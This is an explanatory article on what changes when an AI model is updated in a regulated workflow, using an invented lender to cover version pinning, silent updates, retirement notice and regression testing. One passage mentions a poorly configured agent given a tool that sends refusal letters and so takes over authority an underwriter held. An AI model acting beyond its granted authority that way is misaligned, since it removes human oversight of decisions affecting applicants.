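# What changed when an AI model is updated in a regulated workflow: model version, evidence, authority and reviewer behaviour

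## What an AI-assisted decision process contains and what an update can change

Banks, insurers, hospitals, drug makers and public bodies use AI models in regulated workflows, which are decision processes whose steps, records and responsible persons fall under legal or supervisory requirements. Granting a loan is usually one, and so is releasing a batch of medicine. The organisation normally reviews a model before using it, files the results and names the people who may act on its output. When part of the process later changes, often because the supplier has replaced the model with a newer one, someone has to work out how the decisions differ and how much of the earlier review still holds.

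Identifying what changed in an update is hard because the model is only one component of the decision process and people use the word "update" for very different events.

### The lender

The example throughout is an invented lender that rents a language model from an outside provider. The model reads the loan file for each application (the form, payslips, bank statements and a credit report), writes a short summary and gives a score. The lender's own software recommends approval if the score is at or above a fixed threshold and recommends declining if it is lower. Recommended approvals go through. A senior underwriter, an employee who judges credit risk, upholds or overrules recommended declines. Junior officers chase missing papers and prepare files but may not close them.

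Four elements of this process matter besides the model itself.

*Case evidence* means the documents, data and summaries used to decide a single case, including any summary the model writes. If the underwriter works mainly from the model's summary, a new model that leaves out a seasonal bonus changes her evidence, even though the payslips in the file are the same.

*Decision authority* is who or what may approve, refuse, overrule or escalate a case, by rule and in practice. By rule, the lender's software only recommends an approval, but nobody looks at the file afterwards, so in practice the recommendation is the approval. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a design for decision support with language models, has the model interpret evidence and the organisation define who may decide. Similarly, a provider can change how the model interprets a payslip, but only the lender can change who may refuse a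 loan.

*Reviewer behaviour* covers what people checking AI output open, how long they take, and when they accept or overrule it. A common measure is the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that the reviewer rejects or replaces. Reviewers also form habits around a particular model. An underwriter who has noticed that the summaries tend to miss overtime pay will check for it, and after an update she may keep checking for that fault when it is gone and miss a new one. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, observed that the literature on updating had paid little attention to its effect on the assisted decision process. He discusses update opacity, which is when users cannot say why an updated system now gives a different output for the same input.

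A *decision path* is the sequence of steps and people a case passes through from intake to outcome. The lender has two paths, and only one includes human judgement. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewer's decisions, so it does not show how large the effect is. The point still applies to the lender, because even a good underwriter cannot correct a bad approval she never sees.

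### Two senses of "evidence"

The lender may be asked for two kinds of evidence. An applicant who disputes a refusal wants the *case evidence*, such as her payslips, her credit report and the summary that the underwriter read. A supervisor who asks whether the lender should be using the model at all wants *assurance evidence*, the tests, audits and monitoring results that justify using the system. Neither kind can replace the other, because even a validation report with an excellent average score contains nothing about this applicant's overtime pay, and well-documented individual decisions do not establish that the model treats applicants evenly.

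Updates affect case evidence and assurance evidence differently. The case evidence for a loan refused last March stays the same, as long as the lender kept the summary itself and not just the means of regenerating it. Assurance evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists events that may invalidate this evidence, including model updates, retraining, refreshed data, new tools and changes in scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and feeds it its inputs.

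Improvements also belong on that list. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, states that "every intervention is a new claim". Restricting what a system may do, refreshing its data or adding a human review each implies something about how the system now behaves, and each needs its own evidence. If the lender also sent large approvals to the underwriter, lending might well become safer, but the existing tests would not show it because nobody has measured what she does with approvals.

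According to *Update Opacity* (2026), an update that stays within the limits allowed by the assessment can still alter properties on which the system's trustworthiness depends. If the updated model is as accurate overall as the old one but wrong about different applicants, the underwriter has to learn the model again.

### What people call a model update

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the civil-society organisation The Future Society, analyses 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorts the updates into eight types, with examples including longer outputs, a web-search feature and a phone app. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by where they occur. Some alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Others alter the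 system around the weights, such as prompts, filters, document search, tools and the routing of requests. A last group concerns the surface, for instance when a chatbot behaves differently from the same provider's programming interface.

A lender that keeps only a log of model versions will catch some of this and miss the rest. "Model version" means here the name, number or date by which a provider or user identifies one state of a model. (Usage varies. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, count the model, its prompts and its available tools together as one version, so that for them a new prompt makes a new version.) On the narrower meaning, six common changes look like this:

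| What changes | Does the version label change? | What it can touch at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under a new name | Yes | Case evidence, through the summary; decision path, through the score; reviewer behaviour |
| A new version behind the same name | No | The same three, with no warning to the underwriter |
| The prompt | No | Case evidence; decision path; reviewer behaviour, if the summary's length or tone shifts |
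| The document collection | No | Case evidence; through the score, decision path; reviewer behaviour, if the summary cites different rules |
| The threshold | No | Decision path; decision authority in practice; reviewer behaviour, through workload |
| A new tool | No | Case evidence; if the tool can act, also decision authority and decision path; reviewer behaviour, if she relies on its results |

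New weights can greatly change a system's error rate. Sun and colleagues cite an AI agent that performs statistical tests and should wrongly report a finding at most 10 percent of the time. On one benchmark, its estimated error rate was 8.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78 percent after a swap to Claude Haiku 3.5. This is an extreme case, involving one agent and a switch between two old models to the smaller one. The model name did change, however, so anyone monitoring it would at least have known to check the agent again.

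When a provider puts a new version behind an old name, users can't tell from the name that the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish names for a product line from names for one fixed snapshot, and a product-line name can lead to different models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" has been available under that name since May 2024, while the model behind it has moved through several versions. Even a name with a version number can lead to a different model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reports that since 8 October 2026 Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini calls this product drift, because the name now refers to a different model, and uses version drift for cases where the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it. A documented example of version drift is Anthropic's redeployment of its Fable 5 model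 on 1 July 2026, with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Either kind of drift is a *silent update* if the provider keeps the name and doesn't notify users. Google recorded its redirect in a changelog, so customers who read the changelog had notice.

The prompt is the set of standing instructions sent to the model with each file. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a few lines of prompt made the company's coding product worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction capping the length of the model's messages. A later test found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The name Opus 4.6 stayed the same throughout. Earlier that spring, a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning had also degraded the product without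 a change in model names. Although lending differs from coding, a lender that asks for shorter summaries is making the same sort of change, and the underwriter's evidence no longer includes whatever those summaries omit.

Many systems also let the model search a collection of documents before it answers. The lender's collection would hold its credit policy and guidance notes. If someone uploads a new note on self-employed applicants, the next self-employed applicant may get a different summary and score even though the model's weights haven't changed. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aviation certification, suggests specifying in advance what triggers re-evaluation, such as the collection changing by more than a set amount. The lender still has to choose that amount, and a single new note can matter more than a thousand corrected typing errors.

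Thresholds are separate from the model. In Palamadai Chandrasekaran (2026), *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, a model gives probabilities for yes, no and "to be decided", and a separate rule acts on a yes or a no only if its probability reaches a set threshold. Otherwise the case waits for review or more evidence. Moving the threshold changes outcomes without retraining, so the design stores a policy version beside the model identifier in each record. The lender's rule is simpler but works the same way. A file with a score of 0.83 goes straight through at a threshold of 0.80 and goes to the underwriter at 0.85. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) treats the choice of such a threshold as a governance decision, which needs a named owner and an entry in every record it affects. That seems right for the lender, where lowering the threshold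 by a few hundredths would let more files through without human review.

The effect of adding a tool depends largely on whether it only retrieves information or can also act. A connection to a payroll database adds to the case evidence, while one that lets the model send refusal letters gives it authority that the underwriter used to hold, perhaps without anyone intending it. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a poorly configured agent can exceed its intended authority even without a security breach.

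### Same decisions from a new model, different decisions from the old one

Suppose the provider retires the lender's model and the lender moves to the successor. Before the switch, the lender runs both versions on last quarter's files and gets the same recommendation in every case. In the following months, the underwriter also decides as she would have before. As far as anyone can tell, the update has changed the version label but no decisions, though next quarter may bring kinds of applicant that last quarter did not. The existing assurance evidence names the old version, so the lender must be able to explain why it carries over. But the case for redoing the whole review is weak. In *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, Bradley similarly advises laboratories that a large retraining with little effect on output may need less revalidation than a small configuration change that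 shifts results.

Suppose instead that the provider changes nothing, and the weights, prompt, documents and threshold all stay the same. Declines have piled up for the senior underwriter to review, so the head of lending allows junior officers to close those files themselves. The junior officers read the same summaries she would have read, but they uphold declines she would have overruled. As a result, applicants who would have received a loan in spring are refused in autumn. A log of model versions does not record this, because the change was to decision authority, which also changed the decision path and reviewer behaviour.

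This staffing decision also concerns the people who look after the AI system, because the lender justified its use of the model on the understanding that an experienced person reviewed every decline, and she no longer does. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a system keeps its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while its role changes. A tool introduced as decision support effectively determines the decision because people defer to it.

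### What the lender has to settle

For each change of this kind, the lender must decide what it has to recheck, whom it has to tell and who has to approve the change. It cannot recheck everything each time a guidance note changes, but if it rechecks only when the provider announces a new model, it will miss the change involving the junior officers. It also cannot rely on the provider to tell it about changes. Legal 500 notes that vendors may substitute a model or widen its access to customer information after approval, and that existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a real right to assess the change. It advises filing each vendor notice with the resulting review decision. The provider's model card, a short standard document on a model's intended use, evaluation and limits, is unlikely to cover who at the lender may close a file. The law partly determines what the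 lender must do, but regulators differ on what counts as a change.

An organisation can track the model version, the model's behaviour or the whole decision process. For tracking the version, Facchini recommends requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one, logging which model answered each request and auditing again when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes testing behaviour against measurable written requirements, separately for each kind of risk, and blocking an update that falls short. Tracking the whole process covers the evidence in each case, who may decide, how reviewers act and the route a case takes. It also includes confirming periodically that the system still shapes the decision for which it was approved, a check that Erpenbach calls functional continuity review.

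## The case for tracking the model version

The model version is the easiest of these things for the lender to track. The lender only has to check whether the version string in use, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, matches the one it approved. Nobody has to make the awkward decision of how far a model's behaviour may shift before the shift counts as a change. Abraham and Bucknall propose behavioural thresholds for when a provider must disclose or re-evaluate an update, but they accept that someone would have to choose which behaviours matter, and that providers might do well on the reference tests while their models' behaviour drifts in ways the tests don't cover.

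Tracking the model version also costs very little. The lender's software already sends a model name with every request, so it can store that name with every loan file. Testing the model's behaviour takes staff time and money, and watching how an underwriter works takes more.

Other organisations use the same names for model versions. If a researcher publishes an audit of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, or another bank finds that this version misreads weekly payslips, the lender can look up within minutes whether it used that version and on which applications. The lender's own test scores are much less useful to other organisations because they depend on the lender's files and prompt.

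A recorded version also helps with individual complaints. Suppose an applicant is refused in spring and disputes the decision in autumn. With the file, the prompt, the settings and the version, the lender can run her application again and see whether the model leaves out her overtime pay again. If the lender doesn't know the version, a rerun shows only how the current model handles her old file.

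An approval also needs to specify what is being approved. If a credit committee approves one named model version for unsecured personal loans, an auditor can check whether the software is running that version. Approval of "the use of AI in lending" is too vague to check in this way. The version name also identifies the supplier, so the lender knows whom to ask when the output looks wrong.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers on what they disclose, treats versioning as basic information. One of its 30 indicators about the model itself is whether the developer has published a protocol for versioning and retiring the model.

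### From inventory to rollback

The lender would start with an inventory entry listing the model's exact version, its developer, the company that hosts it (often not the developer), its purpose, the person responsible for it and the tests that support its approval.

It then *pins* the version, which means requesting one fixed model version instead of whichever version the provider currently serves. The alternative is an alias, a name that the provider can point to a new model at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI released an alias called chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A lender that had built on chat-latest would have used four versions in less than five months. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, but the alias does work, and a hurried developer could easily choose it.

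After that the lender waits for notice from the provider. When OpenAI announces a model's retirement, it emails the customers actively using that model. It also provides an optional shutdown date for each model, which a customer's software can look up automatically. This is safer than relying on one employee's inbox. A lender that reaches the model through a software vendor may get no email, because the vendor is OpenAI's customer.

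Someone reads the release notes for each new version or change and works out what they mean for loans. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A lender whose applicants upload photographs of their payslips should do so, while one that receives only typed data can just note the fix.

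The person responsible then approves or refuses the change and files a *change record*, a dated entry stating what changed in the decision process, on what evidence, and who approved it. If the new version turns out badly, the lender rolls back, returning to the old version with its original prompt and settings. Rollback works only while the provider still serves the old version, so the lender should also know how it would handle applications by hand. Even a model that hasn't been retired can become temporarily unavailable. Facchini notes that Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

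HITRUST, which publishes a security framework and an assessment scheme based on it, requires much of this. An organisation must document, test and approve changes to its AI models before deployment, under its existing change control policy for software. This applies whether it upgrades to a new version or switches to a different model, wherever the model came from. When it upgrades a model developed by another company, it must also obtain and review the release notes. An assessor checks a sample of change documents for testing and approval, and may also look for an ongoing measure, such as the percentage of the organisation's models that changed without documentation.

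This is a sensible requirement, and a small lender could meet it by keeping a spreadsheet up to date. But it covers only the deployed model, so the lender could comply and still let junior officers close declined files. HITRUST also says the requirement may not apply if the organisation has deployed no new models or versions in the past 12 months. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the lender will believe it has deployed nothing new. It will see no change to document and no reason to look for release notes, and the assessor may skip the requirement.

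### What a customer can find out about a version

All of this assumes that the label changes whenever the model does. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders can check that. They scored nine companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) that offer their own models through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests. They also scored seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run other companies' models.

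Their scorecard has 29 questions for the nine providers, on subjects that include versioning, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. One rater answered them from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. These are the results that bear most directly on version tracking:

| Question | Providers meeting it |
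|---|---|
| Do model names carry a version or date? | 9 of 9 |
| Do the documents offer a fixed snapshot that customers can pin? | 5 of 9 |
| Do they state which snapshot each alias currently stands for? | 2 of 9 |
| Is there a public changelog? | 8 of 9 |
| Does it describe changes in behaviour as well as launches? | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Does it flag changes relevant to safety? | 2 of 9 |
| Does a safety evaluation name the exact snapshot tested? | 1 of 9 |
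| Can an outsider match the model in the API to its published evaluation? | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives both three and four for changes in behaviour. The average total was 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere came second with 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

The lender's weak point is its release-note review. Nearly every provider publishes a changelog, but most changelogs record launches and prices far more reliably than changes to models already in use. An employee who reads every entry may therefore miss an important change to the model the lender uses. OpenAI's note about the image bug is an example of good practice.

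The lender will also have trouble using the provider's safety evaluations as assurance evidence. OpenAI's detailed report on GPT-5 gives scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers use a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to linking its scores to a released snapshot. It stated that it had evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one that was evaluated. The lender therefore has to base its approval mainly on its own tests of the service it uses.

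A low score means the rater found no public disclosure. Providers may keep careful internal records, and a large bank may learn more under a private contract than a researcher can from a website. But a mid-sized lender probably can't learn much more than the researcher.

The inventory entry also needs to name the model's host, because the same version can produce different output or be retired on a different date depending on who serves it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so two lenders that record the same GPT-5 version can get different output. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect output. Together AI and Groq both serve the open model gpt-oss-120b from the same weights, but only Together AI publishes the precision it uses. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April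 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

### The same name a year later

The best-known early evidence that a model can change while customers are using it comes from 2023. According to Facchini, Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that March and June and found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Both models are long out of date, and later results have been mixed. In 2025, another group reported that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers when tested on 18 biases in managerial decisions.

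Facchini's own study is more useful to the lender because it includes a dated snapshot, the kind of model name a careful customer would pin. Each model played a venture capitalist. It read a short start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran the test on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and in mid-October 2026, using models from five providers and 248,400 requests in total.

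In sixteen runs on the same pitch, each with 5,400 requests, every model gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from less prestigious universities. Six of the models also judged five other pitches in October 2026. This premium held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and investors may have reasons to value it. Facchini used the premium as a large, widespread effect that could be measured again later.

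Of the four models from 2025, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name a year later. Its premium for an elite university had fallen from about €17,000 to about €13,000. In 2025 it also gave more to founders with French names than to those with white American names, but a year later that difference had disappeared. The prompt text was byte-for-byte identical. Facchini estimated nine such effects in each year and found that, taken together, they had changed (p = 0.005).

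The evidence for any particular change is weaker. In the stricter of Facchini's two analyses, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample, none of the nine effects changed significantly after Facchini corrected for testing nine at once. The 2025 responses also carry no record of which model produced them, so the evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code that made the requests. How much the results vary from run to run is also unknown, because Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, within five weeks. GPT-4.1's results barely changed in that time, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the change over the year. But Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in the same five weeks under an unchanged name, and Facchini cannot say whether Anthropic had changed something or the model's results vary that much.

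This gives the lender a reason not to treat an unchanged model name as proof that the model's behaviour stayed the same over a whole year, after which HITRUST's requirement may no longer apply. It does not prove that OpenAI altered a pinned model.

In Facchini's data, the premium persisted in the successor models, though its size changed. A lender that files its findings by version might miss this and treat a bias in the old model as closed once it has moved to the new one. Facchini argues that auditors should test for this kind of bias across a whole class of models, and that its measured size applies only to one model on one date. The lender should check the new version for known faults in the old one.

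### Pinning, fingerprints, contracts and self-hosting

Defenders of version tracking can reply that these are faults in how providers label their models, and that customers can work around many of them.

Pinning deals with moving aliases, and a lender that can pin should do so. It can fix the model's weights but not everything between the weights and the lender's own software, and how much it fixes depends on what the provider means by a fixed version. Facchini read the public documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI at the end of October 2026. Four of the six offer fixed names. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that the model behind the name will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, request routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI warns in its documents that it reconfigures its servers a few times each year and that the same model may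 answer differently afterwards. One person coded these documents with help from a language model, so a second reader might classify some passages differently.

Pinning also doesn't guarantee that an old decision can be reproduced. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Some APIs let the customer reduce this variation with a temperature setting, or with a seed number that starts the random choices from the same point. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such controls reduce variation within one snapshot but don't guarantee that the same snapshot is still available. Some newer models don't offer all of these controls. OpenAI lists no support for custom temperature values in GPT-6 Astra, nor for log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. A rerun of the disputed application may therefore produce a slightly different summary even when nothing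 has changed.

A response fingerprint is an identifier that the provider returns with each answer to show which model or configuration produced it. The lender can store it with the loan file and set an alert for when it changes. The alert would catch a redirect or a configuration change if the provider reports it in the response. From September 2026, Facchini logged the model name returned with every answer, and it always matched the name requested, including for Claude Fable 5.1. Abraham and Bucknall add that the provider supplies this value and that customers have no public way to check it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use.

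Replicate, one of the hosts Abraham and Bucknall studied, uses a stronger identifier for each deployment. This is a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files are altered. Customers can keep calling old versions by their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other fifteen providers and hosts, although Replicate's example suggests that the obstacle is not technical. A hash covers only what the host deploys, so the lender would still have to record its own prompt, documents and threshold.

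Contracts could oblige the provider to keep a version stable or give notice of changes, but none of the public contracts that Facchini read guarantees either for a specific model. They reserve the provider's right to change or discontinue the service and usually leave the customer free to terminate. Anthropic commits to giving 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it does so in documentation it can edit, not in its commercial terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) urges companies that deploy models to press for transparency when choosing a supplier and negotiating the contract, which is when a lender has most influence. The lender should ask in particular for notice of changes to filters and default settings, since documentation about retirement rarely covers them. Such a clause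 gives the lender time and perhaps compensation, but not information about how the change will affect its decisions.

The lender should also check that the contract allows it to test the model. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking or have clauses against competing products, which could also cover benchmarking. Cohere's terms expressly prohibit it. These clauses are not obviously meant to stop a lender from checking its own loan summaries, but it is better to get the provider's written permission before a regulator asks for the results.

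The most complete solution is for the lender to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers. Nobody else can then change or retire the model. Facchini treats this as the case in which a traditional audit still works, because the organisation that is responsible for the system also controls it. The lender could rerun a disputed application years later if it had kept the software and settings along with the weights.

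Self-hosting has drawbacks. It is impossible for models whose developers do not release the weights, which include many of the strongest models. The lender has to run and secure the system, and its own engineers can make unrecorded changes. If they lower the numerical precision to save money, the summaries may change while the file of weights keeps the same name. The lender also loses one of the original attractions of version tracking, an outside supplier that is responsible for how the model runs.

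### When the provider retires the version

A lender that pins its model version avoids unexpected changes until the provider withdraws that version. The lender then has to switch, whether or not the new model is better for its purposes. The amount of notice it gets depends on the provider. The table shows the minimum notice in each provider's documentation as of late October 2026 and what happened to models in Facchini's study.

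| Company | Stated minimum notice | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | gemini-2.0-flash: about 3.5 months |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models; 1 month for others | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
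| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date only |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice their policies state. OpenAI's page confirms the GPT-4.1 dates, with notice on 14 October 2026 and shutdown on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given in this case. An older copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page has the same six-month minimum, so the policy does not appear to be new.

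OpenAI does follow its policy for some models. The same page lists the full six months for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, but GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini have the same shorter period as GPT-4.1. The lender can reasonably plan around six months, but it should know how it would manage in three.

Announced shutdown dates can change. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, contains the text of an email announcing shutdowns, including one on 23 July 2026 for the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20. OpenAI's current page gives 6 January 2027 for that model. The post also includes a correction that another model, text-embedding-3-small, is not being retired. Companies that host models also set their own terms. Microsoft warned on an older version of its retirement page for Azure OpenAI that some models get a retirement date without a deprecation period first. Someone at the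 lender therefore has to keep checking the page of the company that serves the model.

Staff who use a chatbot get less warning than customers who use the API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time. If the underwriter drafts her refusal letters in ChatGPT, an inventory that lists only the API model will not include the tool she uses. She could not look up the exact version herself, because Abraham and Bucknall's rater found no public document from any of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API that stated which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

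When a model is retired, the lender can also lose what it has built around it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, on the same date as the underlying model. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform, so a lender that had tuned GPT-4.1 on its own files could not tune a newer model there. OpenAI is also closing its reusable prompt objects and its Evals platform on 30 November 2026. A lender that stored its approved prompts or test results in those tools needs to copy them out, because they are part of the record of why it approved the old version.

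These lifetimes are short compared with the loans that lenders approve. OpenAI released gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in April 2025 and will shut it down 21 months later, but a borrower may take five years to repay a car loan. If she complains in the fourth year, the lender will still have the version name but probably won't be able to run the model. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it publishes no terms and asks them to contact its sales team. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists. This may make a rerun possible one day, but it doesn't give lenders access.

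A lender using gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 has three months to test the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, take it through the credit committee and prepare the underwriter. The version records will show exactly when the switch took place and who approved it, but not whether the same people would still get loans. In Facchini's study, when DeepSeek's 2025 model was replaced by its 2026 successor, the advantage that founders from elite universities had in getting funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount received fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000, so looking only at amounts would have made the change seem like an improvement. To find out whether something similar would happen to its own applicants, the lender has to put the same files through both models before 14 January, while GPT-4.1 is still available.

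## The case for testing what the new model does

A lender that tests behaviour does not have to rely on the version name. On this view, a change is anything that alters the model's output on the cases that matter. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna is a small change if the recommendations and the facts in the summaries stay the same. Even a pinned version has changed a great deal if it starts leaving out overtime pay. Tests can also detect the effects of the lender's own changes, such as a shorter prompt or a new guidance note.

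The main tool is a *regression test*, which compares the old and new versions on the same cases to find what has become worse. The lender has to choose the cases, define "worse" and decide how much of it to accept.

### Written requirements and a gate

Chishti and colleagues set out a four-step procedure. The lender first writes down what the model must do, with measurable limits. For a coding assistant, they suggest that database code should pass more than 95 percent of its tests, all structured output should follow the required format, and security checks should find no violations. A lender might require summaries to list every source of income in at least 98 percent of files and never to mention an applicant's health.

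Next, the lender sorts its test files by risk, runs each file several times, and stores the results with the prompt and model version. It scores each group of files separately against that group's limit. If a group falls short, a gate blocks the update until someone has rewritten the prompt, changed the workflow or switched to a fallback, and tested again.

Separate scores matter because a gain in a large group can hide a loss in a small one. Suppose the test set has 2,000 salaried applicants and 40 seasonal workers. The new version gets 1,940 of the salaried files right, up from 1,900, but only 16 of the seasonal ones, down from 36. Overall accuracy rises by about one point, even though most seasonal workers now get a wrong recommendation.

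A gate can only hold back an update that the lender controls. It cannot keep GPT-4.1 available after 14 January, so if GPT-6 Luna fails, the lender needs another model or enough underwriters to process applications by hand.

Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure on a small scale, with 25 coding prompts, seven Claude models and three to five runs per prompt. They worked through a web interface that did not show exact versions. Outputs drifted most on tasks that required structured data. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change in infrastructure, but with so few runs they cannot rule out ordinary randomness.

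The lender would have the same difficulty. If a model omits overtime pay in one run out of ten, five runs of the same file will all include it about 59 percent of the time. Chishti and colleagues set their limits by intuition and leave open how many runs are enough and how to tell whether a test set covers the behaviour that matters.

### Better on average, worse for some applicants

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail cases that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these failures negative flips. It covers five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models each solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17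 to 40 of those.

Predicting which cases will flip would save the lender a lot of work. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its word probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder mathematics, but no signal was best throughout. Many also require access that a lender renting a model may not have. The study used small models with no explicit reasoning phase, so larger ones may behave differently, but for now the lender has to compare the versions file by file.

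Suppose it runs both versions on 10,000 past applications and compares their yes/no recommendations. They agree on 9,400 files and disagree on 600. An underwriter reads those 600 without knowing which version recommended what, and decides what the lender's credit policy required:

| | Files | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation | 9,400 | *k* | *k* |
| Different recommendations | 600 | 240 | 360 |

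The underwriter can compare the versions without reading the other 9,400 files. Both versions make the same recommendation on each of those files, so the number they get right, *k*, is unknown but the same for both, and it cancels out. The new version gets 360 − 240 = 120 more files right, which is 1.2 percent of 10,000. At ten minutes a file, reading the 600 files on which the versions differ takes 100 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700.

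Accuracy therefore rises by 1.2 points, but the lender loses 240 formerly correct answers. It should look at which ones. A wrong decline still goes to the underwriter, who may correct it, while a wrong approval goes through unread. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for improving AI agents through controlled releases, bases its gate on such flips, counting the examples that go from pass to fail as well as those that go from fail to pass. (Other compatibility measures start from what users have come to expect of the old version.)

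The comparison doesn't show how accurate either version is, because *k* could be 9,000 or 6,000. For its assurance evidence, the lender still needs someone to check a sample of the files on which the versions agree.

### How many files someone has to label

Labelling a case means having a person establish the correct answer. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) traces the idea of comparing classifiers by their disagreements to McNemar in 1947 and turns it into a procedure for live cases. The procedure starts with a *shadow run*, in which the new version scores live cases without affecting decisions while the old version continues to make recommendations on the same cases.

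Let ρ be the share of cases on which the versions disagree, and Δ the drop in accuracy from the old version to the new. Only disagreements can contribute to Δ, so Δ cannot be larger than ρ. In the lender's example, ρ is 0.06, so the lender knew before the underwriter read any files that the new version was at most 6 percentage points less accurate on those applications. Δ turned out to be −0.012, which means the new version was more accurate.

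The lender also chooses a tolerance ε, say one point. If the shadow run shows with enough confidence that ρ is below ε, the procedure certifies the update without any labels. Otherwise the lender labels a random sample of the disagreements. Each labelled case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so if the lender labels a quarter of the disagreements, each labelled case counts four times. The procedure uses these results to keep a running interval for Δ. It certifies the update once the whole interval lies below ε and raises an alarm once the whole interval lies above zero.

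If the lender sets the error level at 5 percent, the chance that the procedure ever gives a false verdict is at most 5 percent, however often staff check the results and whenever they stop. An ordinary significance test does not keep this limit if someone checks the results every morning and stops as soon as they look good.

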